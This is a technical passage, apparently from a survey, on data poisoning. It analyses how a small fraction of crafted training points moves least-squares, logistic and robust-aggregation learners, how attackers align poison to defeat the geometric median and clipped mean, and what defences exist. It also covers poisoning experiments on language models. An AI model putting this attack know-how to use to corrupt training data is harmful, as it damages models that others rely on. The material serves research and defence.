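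Equivalently, at a given ε the classifier flips once the number of features d exceeds |μ|²/ε², which is 1,600 for 5% poisoning. Hoang's threshold for defended learners depends on ε in the same way.

The average error of real digit classifiers stayed below one half even at 20% poisoning, a level at which the model predicts a complete reversal. The model's attacker has advantages that a real attacker lacks.

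### Shorter points and flipped labels

In this calculation, the attacker can place points of length √d in any direction. If the feasible set instead limits the points to length r, they remove εr units of signal, and the flip threshold becomes |μ|/r. With r = 10, the error for 784 features and 800 samples rises from 3.7% to only 4.8% at 5% poisoning, and the classifier does not flip until ε reaches 20%.

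If r stays the same as features are added, d appears in the formula only through d/n. Doubling both n and d then leaves the damage unchanged, as the claim about the ratio requires. Pixel limits do not keep r fixed, because the length of the longest permitted image grows with √d.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) derives a matching limit for a detector that averages past data and accepts only points within a fixed distance r of that average. If the attacker supplies a share ν of all the data, the average moves by at most rν/(1 − ν) in expectation, however long the attack lasts. Since ν/(1 − ν) equals ε, this limit is again εr.

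An attacker who controls only labels is much weaker. A genuine example is about 28 units long when d = 784, but on average only 2 of those units lie along μ, and the rest is noise in other directions. Adding fresh examples with the wrong label therefore removes 2ε units of signal instead of 28ε. At 5% poisoning the signal falls from 2 to 1.9, and the error with 800 samples rises from 3.7% to 3.9%. An attacker who picks the most damaging examples to mislabel can do somewhat better. The signal removed no longer grows with the number of features, and the flip requires as many mislabelled examples as correctly labelled ones.

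The ratio of features to samples matters even when label errors are random and there is no attacker. El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse a linear classifier trained on two Gaussian classes with random label errors. They find that the best correction for label noise when features are few fails badly when the number of features d is comparable to the number of samples n.

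### Uneven noise and other learners

The noise in real data differs between directions, so the number of features overstates both effects. Anderson and Phillips note that the expected squared error of a sample mean is the total variance across all directions divided by n, so features that barely vary contribute almost nothing. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) gives an upper bound on the averaging classifier's error in which the sum of the squared variances replaces d. The length of an honest point also depends on the total variance. The blank border pixels in the digit images therefore add no sampling noise, though an attacker may still be free to fill them in.

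The model also has no regularisation. Adding a ridge penalty to the averaging rule would shorten w without changing its direction, so the predictions would stay the same. The lasso could help if μ were nonzero in only a few features, because it would set many of the weights that contain only noise to zero.

When the noise is uneven, averaging is no longer the best rule. The best rule gives less weight to directions in which the data vary a lot. To apply it, a learner must estimate the covariance matrix of the features and invert it. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) explains that this inverse becomes unstable when d is of the same order as n. Averaging avoids this problem because it doesn't require an inverse, but unregularised least squares does require one.

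## How far a few points can move a fitted model

The inverse matters because it converts a push on the weights into a movement. Suppose a learner has minimised the average loss over n clean examples, so that their gradients cancel. An attacker then adds a fraction ε of poisoned points, whose gradients at the clean weights average g. To first order, the weights shift by

$$\Delta w \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g,$$

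where H is the curvature of the clean loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. In a direction where the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, a small movement is enough for the clean gradients to balance the push. In a nearly flat direction, the weights travel much further before that happens.

Statisticians call this the influence function and use it to estimate how much one example contributes to a fit without retraining. Paudice and colleagues' attack contains the same inverse. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, describes other attacks that use influence functions to find damaging points faster. It adds that the approximation works badly for deep networks because their loss surfaces are far from bowl-shaped.

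### Flat directions

For squared loss, the curvature along a unit vector u is the average of $(u^\top x_i)^2$ over the training examples. It is small when the examples barely vary along u. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited data, the curvature would be 1 in every direction, but in a finite sample it is lower in some directions by chance. A standard result in random-matrix theory is that the smallest curvature is about (1 − √γ)² and the largest is about (1 + √γ)², where γ = d/n is below 1.

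With the spam filter's 54 features and 200 examples, the smallest curvature is 0.23, so a push in the direction of smallest curvature moves the weights about four times as far as it would with unlimited data. With the digit classifier's 784 features and 800 examples, the smallest curvature is 0.0001 and the weights move about 10,000 times as far. They can move this far because, for any 783 of the images, some direction in the 784-dimensional space is perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only 17 images to determine the weight along that direction.

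These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since real pixels and word counts are neither independent nor equally variable, and the digit classifier was trained with a penalty. A flat direction, in which the training sample happens not to vary, does harm only if new examples vary along it. The blank border pixels, for example, have no curvature at all, but a weight on one of them changes no prediction on a clean image. If an attacker filled in some border pixels, unregularised least squares could fit the poisoned image perfectly by putting weight on them, without changing its predictions for clean images.

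### One added point under least squares

For least squares, an exact formula can replace the first-order rule. Let X be the table of clean features, with one row per example, and let ŵ be the clean fit. The attacker adds a point with features x, whose label y misses the clean prediction by $r = y - \hat{w}^\top x$. The new weights are

$$\hat{w}' = \hat{w} + \frac{r}{1+q}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}x, \qquad q = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

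The first-order rule omits the division by 1 + q. As the weights adjust to fit the new point, its error shrinks and so does its pull on them, until only r/(1 + q) of the original error remains.

If x has the typical length √d and points in a random direction, q is about γ/(1 − γ). That is 0.37 for the spam filter and 49 for the digit classifier. The first-order rule therefore overestimates the movement by a factor of 1.4 for spam and 50 for digits.

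When features have variance 1, moving the weights by Δw changes predictions on new examples by |Δw|² in mean square. Averaged over the direction of the added point, the squared prediction error rises by the same amount. The squared length of $(X^\top X)^{-1}x$ is about γ/(n(1 − γ)³), and (1 + q)² is 1/(1 − γ)², so the rise is

$$|\Delta w|^2 \approx \frac{r^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) gives a formula for ridge regression that reduces to this one as the penalty goes to zero.

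One added point raises the squared error by 0.0018r² for spam and by 0.061r² for digits, a 33-fold difference. At the same poisoned fraction, the digit attacker also has four times as many points. At ε = 5%, ten spam points in random directions, with misses of random sign, raise the error by 0.016r², and forty such digit points raise it by 0.67r², about 40 times as much. If the effects of individual points simply added up, the forty digit points would raise the error by 2.45r², and the difference would be 132-fold. The combined effect is smaller because every added point also adds curvature in directions that the clean sample missed.

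An attacker who chooses the direction of a single point can do much more damage. The most damaging point lies along the flattest direction, where the curvature κ is smallest. Its length is √(nκ), and it raises the squared error by r²/(4nκ). For spam, the length is 6.8, close to that of an ordinary example, and the error rises by 0.0054r². For digits, the length is only 0.28, about a hundredth of an ordinary example's, and the error rises by 3.1r². A longer point in the same direction would do less damage because the model could match its label with a smaller change in the weights.

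### Leverage

The leverage of a training point is how much the model's prediction at that point changes when the point's label changes by 1. For the added point it is q/(1 + q), which comes to γ for a typical point. Every training point's leverage lies between 0 and 1, and in unregularised least squares without a bias the leverages add up to the number of features, so their average is exactly d/n. An average point would pull the prediction 27% of the way towards its own label in the spam filter's training set, and 98% of the way in the digit classifier's.

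The first-order rule also underestimates the effect of removing a high-leverage point. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Newfluence* that when n and d are comparable, the rule's estimate equals the true effect multiplied by one minus the point's leverage. At a leverage of 0.98, the estimate is fifty times too small. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) correct the rule by dividing its estimate by that factor. They tested both versions on film reviews with 512 features each. The uncorrected rule was accurate when reviews far outnumbered features but got worse as they reduced the number of reviews, while the corrected rule stayed accurate. They also planted a photograph of a car labelled as a truck in a training set of 9,600 images. The uncorrected rule tended to underestimate the effect of such planted images, so a defender using it to look for poison could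 overlook them.

Leverage behaves differently in logistic regression, where the curvature a point adds to the loss depends on how uncertain the model is about that point. A point far on the wrong side of the decision boundary adds almost no curvature, so its leverage is close to zero. It still pulls on the fit at nearly full strength, because the gradient of the logistic loss levels off at its maximum. In Cui's simulations of logistic regression, with two examples per feature, the most influential points lay on average near the decision boundary. Those points were clean, however, and few clean points lie far on the wrong side.

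### Copies of the same point

In the averaging classifier of the worked example, forty identical points pull forty times as hard as one. Under least squares they don't, because the model simply fits them. With m copies of a point, the weights move by

$$\Delta w = \frac{m\,r}{1+mq}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}x.$$

As m grows, this approaches the shift that makes the prediction at x exactly equal the attacker's label. The rise in squared error levels off at r²/(d(1 − γ)), which is 0.025r² for spam and 0.064r² for digits. A single digit point causes 96% of this rise, so the other 39 copies add almost nothing. A single spam point causes 7%, and ten copies cause 62%. With copies at ε = 5%, the digit attack raises the squared error about four times as much as the spam attack, compared with 40 times as much when the points have random directions.

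Copies also mask one another's influence when points are removed one at a time. Removing one of forty copies of a digit image changes the fit very little because the other 39 remain. The copies share a total leverage of about 1, or 0.025 each, while the clean images average 0.98. Rubinstein and Hopkins' correction does not solve this, because it predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member alone. Their accuracy theorem requires the contributions of different examples to point in nearly perpendicular directions, but the contributions of copies point in the same direction.

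| Quantity | 54 features, 200 examples | 784 features, 800 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average leverage (d/n) | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Smallest curvature | 0.23 | 0.0001 |
| Rise from one point, random direction | 0.0018r² | 0.061r² |
| Rise from one point, worst direction and length | 0.0054r² | 3.1r² |
| Rise from 5% poison, random directions | 0.016r² | 0.67r² |
| Rise from unlimited copies of one typical point | 0.025r² | 0.064r² |

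### The clean error grows too

The factor γ/(1 − γ) multiplies ordinary label noise as well as poison. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², unregularised least squares has an expected squared error of σ²/(1 − γ) on new examples, which is 1.4σ² with the spam filter's dimensions and 50σ² with the digit classifier's. Poisoning at 5% in random directions therefore raises the clean squared error by a fraction of 0.012r²/σ² for spam and 0.013r²/σ² for digits. For the same r and σ, these proportional increases are almost equal, although the absolute increase is 40 times larger for digits.

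This weakens "more than tenfold" as evidence for the mechanism. Having few samples makes the least-squares fit sensitive to both poison and ordinary noise, so it can explain a large absolute increase more easily than a large multiplier. But r need not be the same in the two tasks. A noisy fit misses ordinary labels by more, so an attacker who can only flip labels will find points with a larger r. Squared error also differs from the share of examples misclassified. The real digit classifier misclassified only 3.7% of clean images, which suggests that its penalty and the redundancy among its pixels had removed most of the inflation.

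### What a penalty changes

A ridge penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$ adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.05, the value in Cui's simulations, the curvature in the flattest digit direction rises from 0.0001 to 0.05. A push in that direction then moves the weights 20 times as far as it would with unlimited data and no penalty, instead of 10,000 times as far. For squared loss, Cui's formula shows the digit task's factor falling from 49 to 1.8, while the spam filter's barely changes, from 0.37 to 0.31. A modest penalty therefore reduces the ratio between the two factors from 132 to less than 6.

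With a penalty, the leverages add up to the effective degrees of freedom, which is smaller than d and measures how many weights the data effectively determine. Zou and colleagues simulated logistic regression with twice as many features as examples, and found an average leverage of about 0.69 under a weak penalty and about 0.05 under a strong one. An unregularised model with the spam filter's dimensions has an average leverage of 0.27, even though it has almost four examples per feature. A single point's pull therefore depends on the effective degrees of freedom divided by n, which equals d/n only when there is no penalty.

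The penalty also gives a guarantee that holds for any training set. Take a loss whose slope never exceeds 1, such as the hinge or logistic loss, and features between 0 and 1, so that no point is longer than √d. At the clean weights, the poisoned points contribute an average gradient of at most ε√d. The penalty makes the total gradient grow by at least λ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the new minimum must satisfy

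$$|\Delta w| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{\lambda}.$$

If the learner divides the total loss by n + k instead of n, the bound at most doubles.

The number of samples, n, does not appear in this bound. At 5% poisoning, the bound is 0.37/λ for 54 features and 1.4/λ for 784. The numerators are the same ε√d that measured the lost signal in the worked example. In practice, n still affects the bound through λ, because learners usually weaken the penalty as their data grow.

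The stability bound is often too loose to be useful. A fitted model's penalty cannot exceed the loss of a model with all-zero weights, so the clean and poisoned weights each have a length of at most about √(2/λ), and the distance between them is at most twice that. The stability bound improves on this only when λ is above ε²d/8. At 5% poisoning, that threshold is 0.017 for 54 features and 0.25 for 784. The stability bound also does not cover either of Paudice and colleagues' classifiers, because the slope of their squared loss is unbounded. In addition, their spam filter had no penalty, and the lasso penalty on their digit classifier adds no curvature.

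### Breakdown in classical regression

Statisticians studied a more extreme version of this question long before machine learning researchers did. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must corrupt to move the estimate arbitrarily far. Much of the theory concerns M-estimators, which minimise a sum of losses over the examples, as least squares and logistic regression do. These results let the corrupted examples take any values, so the attacker is not restricted to a feasible set.

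*Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) gives a breakdown point of 1/n for regression with a convex loss, so one bad example is enough to break the fit, as in Hoang's result for undefended learners. A non-convex loss that levels off for very large errors can do better. However, the paper cites a result by Maronna and colleagues that, with normally distributed features, the breakdown point then falls in proportion to 1/√d. Going from 54 features to 784 would divide it by 3.8, however many examples there are. The averaging classifier's flip threshold, |μ|/√d, falls at the same rate.

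The breakdown point falls faster, roughly as 1/d, for M-estimators of scatter, which estimate how features vary together. In *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter*, first written in 1986, Tyler (2014) discusses the known limit of 1/(d + 1), which is 1.8% for 54 features and 0.13% for 784. Tyler shows that these low values are mainly due to corrupted points that all lie in one plane. Without such points, some M-estimators of scatter have a breakdown point close to one half.

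*Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Redescending M-estimators in Linear Models with Increasing Dimension* (2016) gives a ceiling of about (n − d)/(2n) on the fraction of corrupted examples that any regression-equivariant method can tolerate. A method is regression-equivariant if its weights shift by v whenever $v^\top x$ is added to all the labels. The ceiling falls as the ratio of features to samples rises. An attacker can again use a flat direction, here one perpendicular to d − 1 of the honest examples, which then fit equally well however far the weights move along it. Only the remaining examples constrain the weights in that direction, and the attacker needs to corrupt about half of them.

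With 54 features and 200 examples, this ceiling is 36.5%. With 784 features and 800 examples, it is 1%, or eight images. This result supports the claim about samples and features more directly than any other in this section, because doubling both n and d leaves the ceiling unchanged. It does not apply to ridge or the lasso, whose penalties favour weights near zero and so break the equivariance. A learner with a strong enough penalty can exceed the ceiling, but its fit to clean data will be somewhat biased.

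### How damage grows with the poisoned fraction

When poisoning is too light to cause breakdown, the weights move, to first order, in proportion to ε. Near its minimum, the test loss rises with the square of the distance from that minimum, so the damage should grow as ε². Halder and colleagues prove this for smooth problems whose optimum has positive curvature in every direction. Under these conditions, the damage can follow only whole-number powers of ε, and the leading power is generally the square.

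Their proof assumes that the model starts at the minimum of the test loss, but a model fitted to scarce data does not. For least squares, label noise leaves the fitted model at a point where the gradient of the test loss has size σ√(γ/(1 − γ)), which is 0.6σ with the spam filter's dimensions and 7σ with the digit classifier's. An attacker who knows the gradient's direction, which Paudice and colleagues' attacker could estimate from the validation set, can push the weights in the direction that increases the test loss. The damage then initially grows in proportion to ε instead of ε². This makes it much greater at small ε, and having fewer samples per feature increases it further.

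The measured increases in error don't follow a single power of the poisoned fraction. When Paudice and colleagues doubled that fraction from 5% to 10%, the increase in the digit classifier's error grew 3.5-fold, close to the fourfold growth expected under a square law. Doubling the fraction again to 20% only doubled the increase. For the spam filter, the increase in error grew by about a third with each doubling. These results can't test the theory, because it applies to smaller fractions of poison and concerns loss rather than the share of examples misclassified.

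### Concentrated and diluted damage

Halder and colleagues then construct a problem in which the square law fails. Each example in their regression model involves one of d features, picked at random. Its squared size is heavy-tailed, exceeding t times the minimum with probability t^(−q), so very large examples are more common when q is small. The learner clips each example's contribution at a level τ, which limits the poison but also removes part of the signal in the largest clean examples. The poisoned points have ordinary features, but their labels are wrong by an amount proportional to τ and small enough to avoid clipping.

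When d/n stays fixed, each feature receives only a few clean examples, n/d on average. Most features receive no poison. The few that do, a share proportional to ε, have too little clean data to offset it, so their weights are wrong by about τ. The squared error from poison is therefore of order ετ². With ample data, every feature receives many clean and many poisoned examples, so each weight is wrong by about ετ and the squared error is of order ε²τ². The error is larger by a factor of 1/ε when data is scarce because a few large errors have a larger sum of squares than the same total error spread evenly across the weights.

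The learner wants τ high enough to keep the honest signal and low enough to limit the poison. Clipping costs about τ^(−q) at a fixed ratio and τ^(−2(q−1)) with ample data. At the value of τ that minimises the total, the damage grows as

$$\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)} \ \text{ at a fixed ratio}, \qquad \varepsilon^{2-2/q} \ \text{ with ample data}.$$

With q = 4, the exponents are the 2/3 and 3/2 quoted earlier. Halder and colleagues measure ε as a share of all the training data. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046 and ε^(3/2) is 0.001, while a square law would give 0.0001. Their simulations matched both exponents for q between 1.5 and 4. At q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as they raised the ratio of features to samples.

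This is a clear case of the ratio changing how damage grows with ε, as well as how large the damage is. But if q is below about 1.24, the order reverses, and damage falls faster as ε shrinks at a fixed ratio than with ample data. The result also does not separate spam from digits, because both tasks have too little data for the ample-data law to apply. That law requires a typical feature to receive at least one poisoned point, so ε must be at least d/n. At 5% poisoning, the average would be 0.19 poisoned points per feature for spam and 0.05 for digits. The model is also simple because each example touches only one feature, whereas an image has hundreds of active pixels. Halder and colleagues leave examples that involve several features to future work.

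### Damage curves from language-model training

The model grew out of an experiment on language models. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with various rates of poisoned sequences, which contained either random characters or French translations of English documents. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same design and training schedule, then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word or word fragment.

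The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a non-integer power of ε. The exponent drifted during training, and at the end of a standard training budget it was higher for larger models. This is hard to reconcile with the smooth theory, which allows only integer exponents.

Halder and colleagues suggest that training time takes the place of clipping. Training moves the weights quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones, so stopping after time T limits how far poisoned points can move the weights, much as a ridge penalty does. Longer training picks up more of the true signal in the flat directions, but also more of the poison. If very flat directions are common enough, balancing signal against poison gives a fractional power.

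This step from the regression model to language models is a hypothesis. It assumes that the loss can be treated as a quadratic bowl around a late stage of training, that the training runs happened to last about as long as the balance requires, and that the honest signal and the poison spread over the flat directions according to particular power laws. There is some direct evidence for the flat directions. Halder and colleagues measured the curvature in a model with 168 million parameters and found that a large share of directions were nearly flat. But their explanation uses the ample-data version of the theory, and they did not vary the ratio of parameters to training text independently. They suggest that larger models gave steadier curves because these models have a smaller effective ratio of parameters to data, which would extend the ample-data law to lower poison rates, but they have not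 tested this.

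## Honest points scatter, poisoned points align

Hoang's theorem shows that two standard defences against points with very large gradients fail once a linear model has enough features. Both defences limit how much any one example can contribute to training.

### Working backwards from a gradient

Hoang's one-point attack on undefended models uses gradient inversion, solving for a training point that produces a chosen gradient. Under squared loss, such a point always exists.

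Hoang's lemma is slightly too strong for logistic regression. The labels can only be 0 or 1, and a point that the target weights classify correctly and confidently has almost no gradient. If $w$ is the target and $g$ is the gradient of a single point there, $w^\top g$ cannot fall below about −0.28, and some targets with large weights require a more negative value. The attacker can avoid this limit by shrinking the target, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted label. One unrestricted point can therefore impose any decision boundary on a logistic regression without a bias term, but not every set of weights.

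Exact inversion is usually impossible in a neural network because an image has far fewer adjustable values than the network has weights. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has 3,072. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) instead searched at every training step for new images whose gradients were as close as possible to a malicious one. With 1% of each batch poisoned, three of four training runs diverged under plain gradient descent. Under Adam, a popular variant that rescales gradients, the attack only slowed training.

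Researchers often skip the inversion and inject malicious gradients directly, as Hoang does in experiments. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) justifies this for a form of collaborative learning in which each participant trains a personal model. But *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that an attacker who chooses gradients freely can sometimes harm performance on new data more than the worst data poisoning can.

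### Limiting each gradient

Gradient descent averages the examples' gradients, moves the weights a small step against the average, and repeats. Hoang analyses two robust replacements for the average. The clipped mean shortens every gradient longer than a chosen length Δ to Δ before averaging. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Each gradient pulls the median towards itself with the same strength, one unit, however far away it is.

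Neither replacement lets a single point determine the result. But training stops at any stationary point, where the robust average is zero, so the attacker only has to cancel the honest gradients at the target weights. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that poisoned gradients differ from clean ones in both direction and length, but clipping changes only the length.

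Hoang shows that, for the geometric median, k poisoned points can make the target stationary if and only if the honest gradients there, each rescaled to length 1, have a sum of length at most k. The poisoned points can have zero gradient at the target, because a gradient equal to the median can offset a vector of length up to 1 in any direction. For the clipped mean, the sum of the clipped honest gradients must have length at most kΔ, and the poisoned gradients all point in the direction opposite to that sum.

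### Why the honest sum is short

In linear and logistic regression, an example's gradient is a positive or negative multiple of its feature vector. If the feature vectors scatter equally in all directions, the gradient is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the weights need to move. With d features, typically only about 1/√d of the gradient's length lies along that direction. For 784 features, that is about 1/28, which puts the gradient within about 2 degrees of perpendicular.

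These small useful parts add up because the sign of each error tends to make them point in the correct direction. For normally distributed features and noise-free labels, they average about 0.8/√d per example. The rest of each gradient points in a random direction and mostly cancels out across examples. A million honest examples with 784 features therefore have a total useful pull of about 28,500. An attacker who aligns every poisoned gradient against that pull can cancel it with only about 28,500 points, or 2.9%.

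### The theorem

Hoang writes D, H and P for the quantities called d, n and k here. The theorem has four conditions:

- The honest features are isotropic, meaning that rotating the data would not change their distribution.
- There are at least 1,024 features.
- There are at least 6,272 d ln d honest examples.
- d is at least 169n²/k², or equivalently ε is at least 13/√d.

For any fixed target weights, with probability at least 1 − 2/d over the random honest data, some set of k poisoned points makes the target stationary under the chosen robust average. The constant 13 is the sum of the constants in two bounds from the proof. The average useful pull is at most 12/√d per example, and the sample-size condition keeps sampling noise below 1/√d.

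With 1,024 features, the theorem requires at least 44 million honest examples and a poisoned fraction of about 41%, or 18 million points. With a million features, the required fraction falls to 1.3%, but this still means at least 87 billion honest examples and 1.1 billion poisoned ones. Both cases have tens of thousands of honest examples per feature, so a high ratio of samples to features does not protect against poisoning.

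The conditions do not depend on label noise either. The proof uses only the fact that gradients lie along the features, so it holds regardless of how the honest examples are labelled.

### More clean data can lower the threshold

The proof's bound of 12/√d is generous, since the true value is at most about 0.8/√d. For noise-free linear regression with normally distributed features, the squared length of the honest sum is close to $n + 2n^2/(\pi d)$. The first term is sampling noise and the second is useful pull. The attacker can therefore make any target stationary under the geometric median once

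$$\varepsilon \ge \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d} + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

The table compares this estimate with the theorem. The top four rows fall outside the theorem's conditions.

| d | n | n/d | ε needed (estimate) | Poisoned points (estimate) | ε needed (theorem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 200 | 3.7 | 13% | 26 | – |
| 784 | 800 | 1.02 | 4.5% | 36 | – |
| 784 | 8,000 | 10.2 | 3.1% | 245 | – |
| 1,568 | 1,600 | 1.02 | 3.2% | 51 | – |
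| 1,024 | 44 million | 43,000 | 2.5% | 1.1 million | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 87 billion | 87,000 | 0.08% | 69 million | 1.3% |

With 784 features, going from 800 to 8,000 clean examples lowers the poisoned fraction an attacker needs for complete control from 4.5% to 3.1%. The number of poisoned points needed still rises, from 36 to 245, which helps against an attacker who can add only a fixed number. Doubling both n and d also lowers the required fraction, although their ratio stays the same. The formula gives only the threshold for complete control. Below it, scarce data can still make the damage worse, as in the worked example.

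Hoang separately remarks that when the training set is too small for the theorem to apply, on the order of √(n ln d) poisoned points are enough. When features far outnumber examples, the honest gradients are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the sum of n gradients of length 1 has a length of only about √n. The fraction of poisoned points needed therefore shrinks as n grows.

The constant in the remark is too large to be useful for small datasets. Hoang gives it as 728, but the steps of the proof lead to about 1,030. Even with 728, the bound would require more than 50,000 poisoned images against the digit task's 800 clean ones, compared with 36 in the estimate above. With the corrected constant and a million features, the bound allows poisoned examples to be a minority only when there are more than about 15 million honest ones.

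### Reaching the target

The theorem shows that the target is a stationary point, but not that training will reach it. The clipped mean clips each example's gradient, which in linear and logistic regression is equivalent to replacing the example's loss with one that grows more slowly when the error is large. The new loss is still convex, or bowl-shaped, so every stationary point is a global minimum. If that minimum is unique, gradient descent with small enough steps will reach the target.

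The geometric median has no such guarantee. For linear regression, Hoang suggests drawing the poisoned features from the honest distribution and labelling them with the target model's predictions. These points have zero gradient at the target model.

The poisoned gradients are zero at the target but not slightly away from it. The poisoned points' features scatter just as the honest ones do, so each poisoned point pulls the weights towards the target with only about 0.8/√d of a unit. With ample noise-free data, each honest point pulls equally hard towards the true weights. Because honest points are the majority, the weights drift away from the target. This version of the attack therefore works only if training starts at the target.

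The attacker can fix this by lining up the poisoned features with the direction from the true weights to the target. Each poisoned point then contributes a full unit of pull towards the target, and training moves that way once ε exceeds about 0.8/√d. The alignment in Hoang's geometric argument therefore makes the attack work in practice, even though the proof for the geometric median does not depend on it.

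In logistic regression, by contrast, a point has zero gradient at the target only if all its features are zero, like a blank image, and its gradient is then zero at any other weights too. The sum of the honest gradients, each rescaled to length 1, also stays the same throughout training, because each rescaled gradient depends only on the example's features and label. In a model without a bias term, enough blank points therefore make every set of weights stationary, and training never leaves its starting point. This ruins the model but does not let the attacker choose its weights.

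A ridge penalty adds another term the attacker must cancel. Hoang expects the penalty to give little protection against targets much shorter than 1/λ, though it can rule out longer ones.

### Uneven features and separated classes

Real pixels and word counts vary more in some directions than in others, so honest gradients scatter less than the theorem assumes. The effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction, is a better measure than d. *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* (2024) proves that the effective rank, not the number of features, controls the error of a different high-dimensional median. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) uses the same quantity to analyse the geometric median.

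Suppose one direction holds a tenth of the total variance, so the effective rank is 10. The attacker then needs an ε of about 0.8/√10, or 25%, to move the weights along that direction, compared with 2.9% for 784 isotropic features. Moving the weights along a direction with less variance takes less poison but changes fewer predictions.

Class separation also breaks isotropy. In logistic regression, the honest sum is essentially the averaging classifier from the worked example, with each example's features rescaled to length 1. Each honest example contributes about |μ|/√d of useful pull, so with |μ| = 2, d = 784 features and ample data, the threshold is again 7.1%.

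### Limits on the attacker

Hoang argues that restricting feature values, for example to the range of valid pixels, would not prevent this kind of attack, because the attack depends on the direction of the poisoned gradients and not their length. Pixel limits do restrict direction somewhat, because an image has no negative pixels and so cannot align with a direction that has both positive and negative entries. But the attacker can use two images, one for the positive entries and one for the negative, with errors of opposite sign. If the entries are evenly split, each image exerts about 71% of the pull of an unrestricted point, so the attacker needs about 1.4 times as many poisoned points.

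In Bouaziz and colleagues' neural-network experiments, tighter limits on the poisoned images weakened the attack. It did the most damage when pixels could take any value, less when pixel values had to be valid, and the least when each poisoned image had to stay very close to a real one.

Label flipping was much weaker in the worked example, and Hoang puts the difference at a factor of √d. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) suggests that this factor can understate the danger when the attacker chooses carefully which labels to flip. In tests on small neural networks, such flips did nearly as much damage as a strong gradient attack, even with robust averaging. These tests do not contradict the theorem, because their networks and averaging rules differ from those it covers.

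### Defences that use the shared direction

The theorem does not cover every robust average. Hoang notes that an attacker cannot always gain complete control under the coordinate-wise median, which takes a separate median for each weight, or under the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values for each weight. Both still did badly in Hoang's experiments.

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) lists the geometric median among the natural approaches whose error grows with the number of dimensions. The paper's alternative uses the alignment that makes poison effective. If a few points move the average a long way, many of them must lie far out in some common direction, which makes the variance in that direction unusually large. The algorithm finds that direction, removes the extreme points and repeats.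 For normally distributed data, the remaining error depends on the poisoned fraction but not on the dimension.

The signal would be strong in Hoang's setting. With 784 isotropic features, honest gradients of length 1 have a variance of 1/784 in every direction. If poisoned gradients numbering 2.9% of the honest ones all lie along one line, the variance along that line is about 23 times as large. The geometric median and the clipped mean don't use this information because they process each gradient separately or depend only on its distance from the centre.

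*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) builds a related method into gradient descent. The method averages normally in directions where the gradients vary little and applies a robust estimate where they vary most. In tests on linear regression with 10% of the data replaced by outliers, its error stayed near 0.1 as features were added, while the error of every competing method grew. The outliers came from a fixed distribution and were not designed to defeat the method, but the paper's theory allows arbitrary ones.

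Later work supports this approach. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) gives an error of order √(ε log d) for robust gradient descent with d features. Going from 1,024 features to a million multiplies that error by 1.4, whereas it would multiply an error proportional to ε√d by 31. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proposes removing outlying gradients as a general defence against poisoning, including in neural networks.

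These defences, which use a better average, need enough clean samples per feature to tell a poisoned direction from an accidental one. Prasad and colleagues kept 1,000 samples per feature as they increased the number of features, whereas the digit classifier had about one.

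## What sample size can and cannot buy for any learner

Theorists have worked out how many clean samples such a defence needs for the simplest problem, estimating the centre of a Gaussian cloud. Their result also distinguishes damage that a better algorithm would prevent from damage that no algorithm can prevent. It applies directly to the worked example, where the classifier estimates the class centre μ with a plain average and poisoned points of ordinary length remove ε√d units of signal.

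### Estimating a centre from poisoned data

Replacing the average with a median, taken separately for each feature, works well with one feature but less well with many. If the attacker adds εn points on one side of a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, the median moves by only about 1.25ε, however far out those points lie. With d features, the attacker can shift every median by this amount at once, so by Pythagoras the whole estimate is off by about 1.25ε√d. Diakonikolas and Kane note that an error of this order can persist even with unlimited data.

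With 784 features and ε at 5%, the coordinate-wise median can be off by 1.8 units, while the plain average is off by only 1.4 when the poisoned points are no longer than clean ones. The median therefore protects against points at extreme distances but not against points of ordinary length.

Some error from poisoning is unavoidable, however much data the learner has. Suppose two Gaussian clouds have variance 1 and centres 0.125 apart. They overlap so much that an attacker can turn either one into the same mixture by adding 5% of suitably chosen points. A learner given only the mixture can't tell which cloud was clean, so its estimate of the centre must be off by at least 0.06 for one of them. This holds for any number of features, and the attacker doesn't need to see the clean sample.

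Estimators that come within a constant factor of this minimum do exist. Clean data add a second source of error, the sampling noise of length √(d/n) from the worked example, so the best estimators are off by about

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{d/n},$$

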